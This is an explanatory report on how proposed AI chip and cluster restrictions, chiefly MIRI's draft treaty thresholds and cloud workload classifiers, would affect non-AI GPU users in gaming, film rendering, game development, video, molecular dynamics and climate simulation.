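# Non-AI work on graphics processors under AI hardware restrictions

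## Why restrictions on AI chips reach other users of graphics processors

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images in video games. Film studios now use them to render scenes, chemists to simulate molecules, climate scientists to model the atmosphere, and AI companies to train neural networks. These groups often buy the same chip, and university chemists and machine learning researchers sometimes take turns on one machine.

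Many proposals to slow or supervise AI development target graphics processors, since officials can count chips more easily than they can track software. A rule aimed at AI can therefore affect people who train no AI. It may affect them because of the chip they own, the size of the cluster (a group of linked machines) it belongs to, or a monitor's misjudgment of what it is running. A gamer with one card has some reason to worry about rules on chips but very little reason to worry about rules on clusters, while a university computing center has reason to worry mainly about rules on clusters.

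### What the chip does, and why so many fields want it

An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions quickly, while a GPU has thousands of simple ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how such cores apply one simple operation to a whole array of numbers in a single step. That suits any job that splits into many small, similar pieces.

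Rendering splits this way because a program can work out the color of one pixel without waiting for any other pixel. An airflow simulation divides space into cells and updates each cell from its neighbors. A molecular dynamics program adds up the forces on every atom, moves all the atoms forward one tiny time step, and repeats. Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of parameters W and applies a simple function to the result. Each entry of Wx is a separate sum of products, so thousands of cores can compute the entries at the same time. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes about 2mkn floating-point operations (FLOP), one multiplication and one addition for each of the mkn products. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip does it.

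Training sets the network's parameters. The program runs a batch of data through the network, measures the error L, works backward to find how much each parameter w contributed, and adjusts it: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It then repeats this with the next batch. For a large model, training takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference uses the finished network, as when a chatbot answers a question. Data goes forward through the layers, and the parameters don't change.

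Simulation and AI differ more in the number formats they use than in the chips they run on. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and a 16-bit number about three. Many simulations need the longer formats because rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate coarse rounding, so developers train them in 16 bits or even 8. Chip makers responded by adding tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in short formats far faster than a GPU's general cores can. Nvidia, the largest maker, also builds tensor cores into its gaming cards, so all of its recent gaming cards can serve as modest training chips.

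### A draft treaty and its thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers expect that superhuman AI, if built with present methods, would cause human extinction. Its governance team has drafted a complete treaty to prevent this, with commentary on each article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. But few proposals define their terms as fully, so readers can check how this one would affect a render farm.

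The caps themselves don't restrict such a farm, because they apply only to training runs, which the draft defines as processes that optimize an AI's parameters. Anyone may carry out a run of up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval and monitoring, and one above 10^24 is illegal. Further training of models that predate the treaty has a lower ceiling, 10^23. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A weather center could spend 10^25 FLOP on forecasts without breaking any of these limits.

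Enforcement is difficult because an inspector outside the building cannot see a training run, so the proposal adds a second threshold, for hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents must go into a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centers.

Scher and colleagues chose the number by estimating how fast an unmonitored cluster could break the training caps. They assume that 16 H100s compute in an 8-bit format, at about twice the 16-bit rate, and that training runs at half the theoretical speed. At the resulting rate of roughly 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the prohibition threshold of 10^24 FLOP in two years. They based the number only on what a cluster could do, regardless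 of how its owner uses it.

### Owning the chip

The best-known restrictions on the chip itself are US export rules, which depend largely on a chip's rated performance. The MIRI draft has provisions of this type too, although it is meant to avoid relying on them. Its definition of "AI chips" begins with circuits designed primarily for AI, then lists GPUs without qualification, then adds that hardware built for other purposes may count if people can repurpose it effectively. A gaming card is not designed primarily for AI, but it fits the rest of the definition because it is a GPU and can be repurposed. The draft acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. It leaves the exact wording to a future annex and bases its main obligations on total capacity.

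The direct burden on someone who owns a card or two is small, because owners below the cluster threshold would not have to register their chips. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and identify people assembling larger clusters, and the commentary suggests watching sales of more than one H100-equivalent.

The indirect effects could be larger, though the commentary discusses them only briefly. The coalition could cap yearly production of AI chips. Member states would also need its authorization to sell any "advanced computer chip" to a country outside the treaty, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with a manufacturing process of 28 nanometers or finer, and nearly every graphics card of the past decade qualifies. The draft also restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and the commentary gives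 research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as an example of what the coalition might also restrict. On a broad reading, this could hold back the next generation of gaming cards.

Scher and colleagues expect little spillover from monitoring chip production, because today's AI chips stand out by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiplication parts. Gaming cards also have matrix-multiplication parts but generally lack high-bandwidth memory, so the distinction seems workable for now. Scher and colleagues do not discuss how a halt in chip design would affect games, film or simulation.

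### The size of the cluster

The draft calls a cluster above the threshold a "covered chip cluster" and defines the term broadly. Chips count together if they are physically co-located, if the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if someone has networked them to perform workloads together. The examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building and "every supercomputer".

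In April 2026 MIRI widened the definition to count memory as well as speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the loophole this addresses, in which an evader could spread a training run over thousands of small sites, each just under the limit, and link them over the internet. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles an evader's costs and forces them to use five times as many sites.

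The memory test also affects people who aren't trying to evade the restrictions. Film scenes and large simulations need a lot of memory, and manufacturers sell workstation cards with plenty of it relative to their speed. Fourteen cards with 96 gigabytes each would exceed the new limit. It is unclear which memory counts. The post first refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a type found mainly in data center chips, but the revised definition uses "accelerator memory", which seems to include the ordinary graphics memory on gaming and workstation cards. The post doesn't mention rendering or simulation.

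An earlier American rule also used cluster capacity, but at a far larger scale. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), created two reporting duties. The first required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). Running simulations could not trigger this duty. The second applied to companies, individuals and any other entities that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster housed in one data center, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". That phrase describes a capacity, so on the natural reading an owner who had never trained a model would still have had to report.

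Hardly anyone outside AI would have needed to report a cluster. The threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate, some 6,300 times the MIRI threshold. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could complete a 10^26 training run in under twelve days, so the Order's cluster and training-run thresholds roughly matched. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time, in *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, that the Order did not make clear which number format the operations should be in, which matters for mixed hardware. Counted in 8-bit operations, half as many H100s would have reached the threshold. Owners only had to disclose a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, and nobody would have monitored its use. President Trump rescinded the Order in January 2025.

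### How many gaming cards make a covered cluster

The threshold in the MIRI definition is the capacity of sixteen H100s, which is 16 × 990 = 15,840 trillion operations per second. A cluster of identical cards therefore reaches it at 15,840 / r cards, where r is one card's "dense" 16-bit rate in trillions of operations per second. The draft excludes a second figure that makers advertise, which is about twice as high and applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data.

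MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That implies a dense rate of 99 to 330 trillion operations per second for consumer hardware and a threshold between 48 and 160 cards. A top gaming card belongs at the fast end of the range, perhaps beyond it. If each card had exactly a third of an H100's capacity, 48 cards would match the limit and the forty-ninth would exceed it. Cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each would exceed the memory limit sooner, at the forty-first card. These figures are approximate because the ratio describes consumer machines in general, not a specific model, but the threshold is probably a few dozen of the best cards.

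Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty would not affect ordinary people, mainly because no household is likely to own enough chips to cross its threshold. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals have anything comparable. Nobody would cross the threshold, they note, by keeping a few old gaming consoles. The bandwidth limit of 25 gigabits per second is also higher than the speed of almost any home internet connection. This reasoning seems sound for private homes.

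Institutions are more likely to be affected. A footnote in MIRI's summary describes 16 H100s as about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. Several departments commonly share such clusters, so if the machine learning group's chips push one over the limit, the chemists who use it also come under supervision. A studio might exceed the limit without owning anything that looks like a cluster. Fifty artists in one building, each with a card worth a third of an H100, have nearly 17 H100-equivalents between them, and the draft does not define how close together chips must be to count as co-located. The draft also does not mention volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend their home computers to a scientific project, but its wording about chips networked to perform workloads together may cover it.

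The threshold could also fall. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of 8 H100-equivalents, and the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for thirty days if delay posed a security risk. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. A monitoring threshold would have to shrink at the same rate to stay equally protective. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would drop below one in three years and to about a fifth of one in four, the capacity of a good gaming PC. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and possibly infeasible, which is one reason they give for restricting AI research too. Keeping consumer hardware free of monitoring under the treaty therefore depends on the research restrictions working.

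### Judging what a registered cluster runs

The registration rules would apply regardless of what the owner computes. Each government would send the technical body a list of its covered clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into larger monitored data centers, where their owners could still use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. That argument holds for a simulation that runs overnight, but less clearly for an artist whose graphics card drives the screen on their desk.

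The owner may continue non-AI work. According to the commentary, monitoring would confirm that data centers engage only in "non-AI activities or permitted AI activities", such as running old models. The draft also allows lighter checks where AI use is unlikely, and acknowledges that military and intelligence data centers may exceed the threshold for purposes unrelated to AI. It contains no exemption from registration for rendering, game development, video production or physical simulation. It names climate modeling and drug discovery as permitted subjects of AI research, but this does not exempt a group running a conventional climate model on a covered cluster.

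The effect on other users then depends on whether inspectors can tell their work from AI work. The draft lists tools inspectors could use: cameras, devices on the chips, operators' declarations, reruns of declared work to check those declarations, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The technical body could also limit how chips operate. For example, it could restrict number formats, expressly to separate AI from non-AI work. A ban on short formats might not affect a simulation that uses 64-bit numbers, but it would slow a program that does part of its arithmetic in 16 bits for speed.

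Heim and colleagues worked out a milder version of the same idea for cloud companies, which already collect much of the relevant data for billing and maintenance. The company would first identify which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model efficiently. It would then gather labeled examples of different workloads on them and use these to set thresholds or train a workload classifier, a program that estimates from measurements what kind of work a GPU is doing. Customers who wanted the hardware would prove their identity and declare what they planned to run. The classifier would check the declarations, and staff would follow up on low-confidence results.

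Heim and colleagues think that a provider can "likely" distinguish graphics and scientific computing from AI by observable properties. One is the number of operations in each number format, because AI work favors short formats. They expect these counts to separate AI from most scientific computing, but only "possibly" from gaming. They note that providers do not usually collect such detailed readings on individual customers. They also warn that even a 5 percent error rate, about what published classifiers had achieved, may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

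Under the cloud proposal, the small size of their jobs would protect most non-AI users more than the accuracy of the classifier. Frontier training in 2024 used tens of thousands of chips, so the provider would rule out the vast majority of work, including a studio's rental of 200 H100s, before running any classifier. Under the MIRI draft, the same studio would be using a cluster more than twelve times the limit. A cloud provider unsure about a job would investigate further, but under Article VII of the draft, an operator must switch off a cluster's AI hardware if the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about that hardware.

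## Rendering, game development and video production: what runs and on how many processors

Most people who own a graphics card own just one, in a PC they use for games. The best public record of those cards is Valve's monthly hardware survey of people who use Steam, its online game store. In November 2026 the most common card was Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070, found in 3.68 percent of surveyed machines, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*. The RTX 3060, released in 2021, was second with 3.57 percent. Judd's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) gives the makers' shares as 72.3 percent for Nvidia, 19.2 percent for AMD and 8 percent for Intel.

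MIRI's revised cluster definition also counts memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same survey, puts 35 percent of machines at 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, 21 percent at 12, 17 percent at 16 and 2.3 percent at 24. These shares are uncertain, because the 16-gigabyte group shrank by more than nine percentage points in a month while the shares of individual card models hardly moved. TechPowerUp suspects a bug in how Steam reads memory, and Judd suspects a sampling error or a change in detection. HotHardware doubted an earlier edition, which put the 16-gigabyte group at 25.9 percent, and guessed that Steam was including integrated graphics chips that borrow the PC's main memory. The survey also covers only users who opt in. Still, even a 24-gigabyte card holds less than 2 percent of the 1,280 gigabytes that would make a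 cluster registrable, so no plausible correction would bring an ordinary player near the limit.

Players' cards still add up to a great deal of hardware. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, counts 11.2 million graphics boards shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and 44.8 million in 2025. If the average board had a tenth of an H100's capacity, the low end of MIRI's range for consumer hardware, that quarter's shipments would come to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, spread across millions of homes. Even without restrictions, gamers are already losing hardware to AI through the market. Peddie attributes the third quarter's 9.9% drop mainly to AI demand, which has absorbed memory and components and pushed prices past what many buyers will pay. He expects yearly shipments to fall to 33.6 million by 2028.

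### What sales figures leave out

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, puts everything else at about $8.2 billion, or 7 percent. Nvidia calls this category "Edge Computing", and it includes robotics, cars and equipment for mobile phone networks as well as graphics, so the 7 percent is not the share of graphics in Nvidia's business.

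Nvidia stopped reporting gaming and professional graphics cards separately in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports sales of graphics solutions as a separate segment*. Our World in Data (2026) compared eight quarters that appear in both formats and found that the new Edge Computing category equals the sum of the old categories outside data centers, so figures from a year earlier allow a rough split. In the quarter to October 2025, the combined category brought in $5.8 billion. Gaming accounted for $4.3 billion, according to The American Bazaar, and professional visualization, the category for workstation cards, accounted for $760 million, according to Nvidia. Gaming was therefore about three quarters of the category, while professional cards were 13 percent of it and 1.3 percent of Nvidia's total revenue.

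Even the old split recorded what Nvidia sold, not how buyers used it. The professional category included the DGX Spark, a small computer for AI developers that began shipping that quarter. Wccftech's *NVIDIA moves gaming segment under edge computing* reports that strong demand for workstations drove the combined category's growth in early 2026, while consumer PC demand slowed. Film studios and AI developers both buy workstation cards, and the revenue figures don't separate them. Data center revenue also includes some non-AI work, since it covers chips in supercomputers that run simulations and in cloud machines that render. Sales figures therefore set neither an upper nor a lower bound on non-AI work.

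### How a film frame is made

Accounts from the studios are better evidence of use. Christensen, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *RenderMan XPU*, describe the newest version of Pixar's renderer, which runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), on GPUs, or on both together. Its method is path tracing, which follows light backward from the camera:

1. The program sends a ray through a pixel into the scene and finds the first surface it meets. The scene's geometry sits in nested boxes, so the program can skip everything inside a box that the ray misses.
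2. At that surface it runs a shader, a small program that works out color, roughness and other properties of the material at that point.
3. It picks a point on a light and sends a second ray toward it. If nothing blocks this ray, the light contributes to the pixel.
4. It picks a new direction at random, favoring directions in which the material reflects strongly, and starts again from the surface.

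A path ends when the ray leaves the scene, the path reaches a maximum number of bounces, or a random draw stops it early. The pixel's color is a weighted average over many paths. The random error, which appears as grain, shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving the grain takes four times the work.

One of Pixar's test images, a child's bedroom, measures 1,024 by 554 pixels and uses 1,024 samples per pixel, so it needs about 581 million camera paths, most with several bounces. The GPU processes these paths in batches of about 500,000, while each CPU thread uses batches of 1,024. The GPU finished the image 8 times faster than the previous, CPU-only version of the renderer. The new version was also 2.3 times faster on the CPU alone, so much of the gain came from better software. With the same software, the GPU was about 3.5 times as fast as the CPU.

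Memory is the harder constraint because a ray can bounce anywhere, so the renderer needs the whole scene's geometry in memory. A train station from the film *Coco* breaks down into 72.4 million tiny polygons, which would take 21.2 gigabytes uncompressed. Pixar's engineers compress them to 6.2 gigabytes, so the scene fits on a 16-gigabyte card with room for its other data. Surface images, called textures, can exceed any card's memory, so the renderer loads only the pieces it needs. The largest scenes still render only on CPUs, which usually have more memory.

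For this reason, many studios long used GPUs for previews and CPUs for final frames. Christensen and colleagues report that Disney and the effects company Weta built separate programs for the two jobs. At Pixar, artists have used a GPU previewer for more than twelve years to adjust materials on screen. This work comes in bursts. When an artist changes something, Pixar's new renderer first produces a coarse image on the CPU alone, because the program cannot interrupt a GPU partway through a task. It starts using the GPU only if the artist makes no further changes for a moment.

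### Pixar's hardware against the limit of 16

AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026) describes Pixar's machines in unusual detail, though it is an advertisement for the AMD CPUs in them. Pixar renders final frames and runs physics simulations on a render farm built on AMD server CPUs. AMD doesn't give the farm's size or mention any GPUs in it. A server CPU hardly fits the MIRI draft's definition of an AI chip, so a farm like this would count as roughly zero H100-equivalents, whatever its size.

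Pixar's documented GPUs are in the machines its artists use. Each top-end machine has two CPUs and four GPUs, and software divides it into four virtual workstations with 47 CPU cores and one GPU apiece. AMD doesn't name the GPU model. Pixar's published benchmark used Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory and a dense 16-bit rate of about 155 trillion operations per second, or 0.16 H100-equivalents. If the artists' machines had the same card, the totals would be:

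| Four-artist machines | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Graphics memory | MIRI limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 192 GB | none |
| 7 | 28 | 4.4 | 1,344 GB | memory |
| 26 | 104 | 16.3 | 4,992 GB | memory and speed |

The studio would exceed the memory limit with its 27th artist and the speed limit with its 103rd. MIRI's wording doesn't make clear which kinds of memory count. If the A6000's ordinary graphics memory doesn't count, nearly four times as many artists could work in one place without registration. A studio that makes animated features almost certainly has more than 27 artists who need a GPU, and quite possibly more than 103. Studios normally keep servers like these together in a machine room, so the owner would have trouble arguing that they aren't co-located.

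Pixar's arrangement also bears on the draft's requirement that smaller clusters move into larger monitored facilities. Its artists already work on virtual machines, so a GPU need not be at its user's desk. Distance could still make editing less responsive. Christensen and colleagues put considerable effort into cutting many material edits from tens of seconds to milliseconds, so that an artist can drag a slider and watch the surface change. A data center in the same city might preserve that responsiveness, but one on another continent would not.

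Render farms may also come to use GPUs. The new renderer's designers wanted it to run on existing CPU farms and to let studios add GPUs easily. *Toy Story 5* is the first Pixar feature with final frames from the new renderer, although Pixar used the older, CPU-only one for other parts of the production. Thacker (2025), writing for the trade site CG Channel, reports that Pixar plans to retire the older renderer in a future release. According to AMD, the new renderer was up to twice as fast as the old one on a sequence from the film when it used only CPUs, and up to four times as fast when it used CPUs and GPUs together. A farm with two A6000s in each machine would exceed the memory limit at the fourteenth machine and the speed limit at the fifty-second. A studio could avoid registration by keeping its farm on CPUs, but on AMD's figures it would lose perhaps half of its possible speed.

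A render farm can be divided among several buildings because rendering needs little communication between machines. A 100-minute film at 24 frames per second has 144,000 frames, and each machine can work on its own frame without exchanging results with the others, whereas chips training a model together must keep combining their updates. Dividing the farm might still not avoid the restrictions, because the draft also counts chips together if someone has networked them to perform workloads together. A single queue that hands out frames to several buildings could meet that description.

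### Artists who work alone

The same software runs on a single PC. Pixar sells individual licenses for $595 and lets students and artists use it free for non-commercial work. Pixar held a contest in 2025 that 239 people entered and 109 finished with an image. The first- and second-place artists rendered on their own computers, and the first-place artist worked at half resolution until the final version to save time. Twenty-two entrants used a free cloud service. They submitted 569 projects, which took a little over 66 days of computing in total, or just under three hours each. The third-place artist reported that the cloud rendered about twice as fast and allowed ten to twenty more revisions.

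The contest rules required the CPU-only renderer, so none of this rendering depended on GPUs. The example still illustrates how restrictions could affect an artist who owns one card, since rules on chips could change what the artist can buy and rules on clusters could change what the artist can rent. A cloud company with a few hundred GPUs would be far over the MIRI limit even if no customer used more than one or two, and any registration, monitoring or shutdown would apply to the whole cluster.

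### A game developer's day

A film studio can take minutes or hours to render a frame, but a game that runs at 60 frames per second has less than 17 milliseconds. Game developers therefore compute some of the lighting in advance. In light baking, a program traces light paths through a level, calculates how much light reaches each fixed surface, and stores the result as a texture. The finished game only has to look up the values. Baking is nearly the same computation as path tracing for film, and it similarly needs enough memory to hold the level's geometry and light textures together. One good card can bake a level while the developer does something else, and a larger studio can divide the level among several machines.

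Developers spend much of their waiting time on shader compilation, which makes little use of the GPU. The developer writes a shader once, and a compiler on the CPU translates it into instructions for each type of graphics processor. Large games have many thousands of shader variants, so studios often spread the compilation across the CPU cores of many machines. A restriction on GPUs would not affect this work.

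Testing uses the GPU for its original purpose, drawing the game. Even the most popular card in the Steam figures is in fewer than one machine in 25, so a developer needs to test the game on many models, including old and slow ones. Each test machine normally has one card and runs its own copy of the game, so the machines don't need to share work.

The number of graphics processors a game studio has depends mostly on how many people it employs, with some extra machines for testing and baking. Studios rarely publish inventories, but the limits can be converted into headcounts. An RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes of memory, so a building would reach MIRI's memory limit at the 107th card, compared with the 41st for 32-gigabyte cards. A small independent team would be under the limit with either card. A studio with several hundred developers in one building is probably over it if regulators count the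 whole building as one site, even though the cards work separately.

### Cutting and encoding video

Video editing uses different parts of the GPU. Cameras record compressed files, in which most frames are stored as changes from neighboring frames, so the computer has to reconstruct a frame before an editor can alter it. Modern GPUs do this in a decoder, a fixed-function unit that handles only particular video formats. The general cores then apply effects such as color correction, blurring, resizing and layering of images, mostly by repeating the same arithmetic for every pixel. Another fixed-function unit, the encoder, can compress the finished frames. Many productions compress them with CPU software instead because it can give better quality for the same file size, although it is slower.

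The memory that video production needs depends on the size and number of uncompressed frames held at once. A 4K frame has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, or about 8.3 million. With four 32-bit values per pixel (red, green, blue and transparency), it takes up 133 megabytes. A second of film at 24 frames would fill 3.2 gigabytes, but editing programs normally hold only the few frames they are working on, so simple cuts run well on an 8-gigabyte card. An 8K frame is four times as large, and effects that combine many layers or compare many frames need cards with more memory.

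One card is usually enough for one editor, though a specialist who applies heavy effects or corrects color in high-resolution footage may have two or more. A company with many videos to encode can give each machine a separate file or a separate section of one file. Like a game studio, a post-production company therefore accumulates cards as it adds workstations, and a few dozen workstations with large-memory cards could exceed the memory limit.

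Some restrictions would harm video work much less than others, because graphics cards decode and encode video in fixed-function units. These units cannot train a neural network, so a chip maker could slow a card's matrix arithmetic without slowing them. An editor who mostly cuts and exports would barely notice, except in effects that use neural networks. A rule that kept the card off the market, or an order to switch off its cluster, would take away the video units too.

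## Simulation and volunteer computing: what runs and on how many processors

A chemist can simulate a protein on one gaming card, while a recent climate simulation took 20,480 data center chips. Much scientific simulation happens at shared university and national computing centers. Under MIRI's draft treaty, these centers would be registered regardless of what they run.

### One time step of molecular dynamics

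A molecular dynamics program tracks the position and velocity of every atom in a small volume, such as a protein surrounded by water. GROMACS is one of the most widely used programs of this kind, and Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), in *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange*, describe how it runs on GPUs. Each time step has three main parts:

1. **Forces between near atoms.** The program goes through all pairs of atoms closer than a cutoff distance, typically about a nanometer. For each pair it computes the near part of the electrical force and the van der Waals force, which pulls atoms together at moderate distances and pushes them apart at short ones. A common formula for the van der Waals energy at distance r is 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶], where ε and σ depend on the types of atom. The program also adds the forces from chemical bonds, which act roughly like springs.
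2. **Long-range electrical forces.** Electrical forces fade too slowly to ignore beyond the cutoff, but 100,000 atoms form about five billion pairs. The program therefore spreads the atoms' charges onto a regular three-dimensional grid. A fast Fourier transform rewrites the charge pattern as a sum of waves, the program multiplies each wave by a known factor to get the electrical potential, and a second transform turns the result back into values on the grid. Each atom's force then comes from the grid points around it. The work grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms.
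3. **Moving the atoms.** The program adds up the forces F on each atom of mass m and applies Newton's law: v ← v + (F/m)Δt, then x ← x + vΔt.

The time step Δt is usually about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), because bonds vibrate so fast that longer steps make the calculation unstable. One microsecond of simulated time therefore takes about 500 million steps. GROMACS's fastest steps take 100 to 200 microseconds of real time. At 200 microseconds per step, the simulated microsecond takes about 28 hours. A simulated millisecond would take more than three years, and many biological processes occur on that scale.

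### Why one card is often enough

Adding GPUs does little to shorten this wait. GROMACS splits a simulation by giving each GPU a region of space, and neighboring GPUs must exchange the positions of atoms near their borders at every step. Launching an operation on a GPU takes 2 to 10 microseconds, and a typical step needs about twenty launches. A program can overlap these delays with other work only if each GPU has enough to compute. Doijade and colleagues find that communication becomes a bottleneck below roughly 100,000 to 200,000 atoms per GPU. Studies of biological molecules commonly simulate tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms in total, so there would often be too little work for a second GPU.

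Welch, Laughton and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications*, reached a similar conclusion by testing the five programs that almost all researchers in the field use, on simulations of 21,000 to 3 million atoms. They ran all their GPU tests on single GPUs and judged that most jobs still run best this way, since dividing a simulation among several GPUs helps only above about 10 million atoms. One Nvidia V100, a data center GPU from 2017, was about as fast as a server with two 64-core CPUs. A GH200, which combines a CPU with an H100-generation GPU, was about ten times faster than the V100, though it also ran newer software.

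Small simulations may not use the full capacity of even one GPU server. *Node-Level Performance and Energy Characterization of Flagship Science Applications on SuperMUC-NG* (2026) reports tests of the simulation program LAMMPS on a single server. The program's speed rose steeply as the simulation grew to about 400,000 atoms, then leveled off at 500 million atom-steps per second, about twelve times the CPU rate.

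Molecular dynamics also runs well on gaming cards. Most GROMACS simulations use mainly 32-bit arithmetic, which gaming cards process quickly, and few need the 40 to 96 gigabytes of memory on a data center GPU. Laboratories can therefore use gaming cards for this work, and a rule restricting those cards would affect them directly.

Researchers do use many GPUs at once for ensembles, in which they run many copies of a simulation from different starting points, or with different drugs or mutations, and pool the results. The copies don't communicate while they run. GENCI, which provides France's national supercomputers, describes a large example in its *Annual Report* for 2025. A project called DynaRepo used one of these supercomputers to simulate 700 molecular systems for a combined 1.1 milliseconds of simulated time, or about 1.6 microseconds each. A laboratory running 17 copies at once on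 its own H100s, one per card, would exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Running them one after another on a single card would keep it far below the limit but take 17 times as long.

Average use is modest even among researchers with access to a national machine. GENCI's committee for molecular modeling in biology evaluated 47 projects in 2025 and allocated about 8 million GPU hours, measured in V100 hours. That equals about 19 V100s running all year for each project, or 2.5 H100-equivalents at the V100's 16-bit rate. Some of those hours went to predicting protein structures with AI rather than to molecular dynamics.

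### Climate and weather

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each one. At every time step it calculates how much air, heat and water passes between neighboring cells, then updates them all. In a simple one-dimensional version, a wind of speed u blowing from left to right changes the temperature of cell i as follows: Tᵢ ← Tᵢ − (uΔt/Δx)(Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁), where Δt is the length of the time step and Δx is the width of a cell.

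Smaller cells need shorter time steps, because the calculation can become unstable if the wind crosses more than about one cell per step. Halving the horizontal spacing gives four times as many cells and twice as many steps, so it takes about eight times the work.

Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, ran the ICON model over the whole globe with cells 1.25 kilometers wide. Its atmosphere had 336 million columns with 90 levels each, or about 30 billion cells, and advanced in steps of 10 seconds. The model also included the ocean, sea ice, vegetation and the carbon cycle. Its state alone takes up about 8 terabytes as 64-bit numbers, and the simulation needed the memory of at least 2,048 GH200 chips. On that many chips, it covered 32.7 simulated days per real day. On 20,480 chips of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, it covered 145.7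 simulated days per day, so ten times the hardware gave about 4.5 times the speed.

Klocke and colleagues ran the atmosphere and land on the GPUs and the ocean on the CPUs in the same chips. They put the ocean on the CPUs because its model has to solve a system of equations that spans the whole sea surface, and most of that calculation is data exchange with little arithmetic. The ocean also changes slowly, so its model can take longer time steps and exchange heat, water and carbon with the atmosphere only once every ten simulated minutes.

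The atmosphere model spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so it uses little of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity, but all of that capacity still counts toward a limit set in H100-equivalents. On the assumptions behind MIRI's limit, 20,480 H100s could complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, so an inspector would have good reason to check what a machine like JUPITER is doing.

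Coarser models need much less hardware. Klocke and colleagues ran a 10-kilometer version on 32 to 512 chips, and by 512 each GPU had too few cells to use its full capacity. They estimate that a 40-kilometer version could use only about ten chips effectively. Ten GH200s are below both the speed and memory limits in MIRI's revised definition, while the 10-kilometer runs exceeded both. Studies of climate over centuries mostly use coarse models, partly because they have to simulate thousands of days per real day, and these models have usually run on CPUs.

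Weather research has also been slow to move to GPUs. GENCI's environment committee describes GPU use in its field as growing "but still fairly limited". One French group did use 50,000 GPU hours to study extreme winds in tropical storms with the weather model Meso-NH. That is equivalent to running 16 GPUs for about 130 days.

### Engineering

Engineers who simulate airflow through a compressor or stress in a bridge first divide the object, or the space around it, into small elements. Physics gives each element an equation linking its unknown value, such as pressure or displacement, to its neighbors' values. These equations form a system Ax = b, where x holds the unknowns, b holds the known forces or sources, and A records which elements affect each other. For a structure, A describes stiffness and x how far each point moves. Many flow simulations solve such a system for the pressure at every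 time step.

The matrix A is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero. A flow problem with 50 million cells, each linked to six neighbors, has about 350 million nonzero entries out of 2.5 × 10^15. The program stores only the nonzero entries. It guesses x, computes the error r = b − Ax, uses the error to improve the guess, and repeats until the error is small enough. Each nonzero entry takes only one multiplication and one addition, so the GPU spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory.

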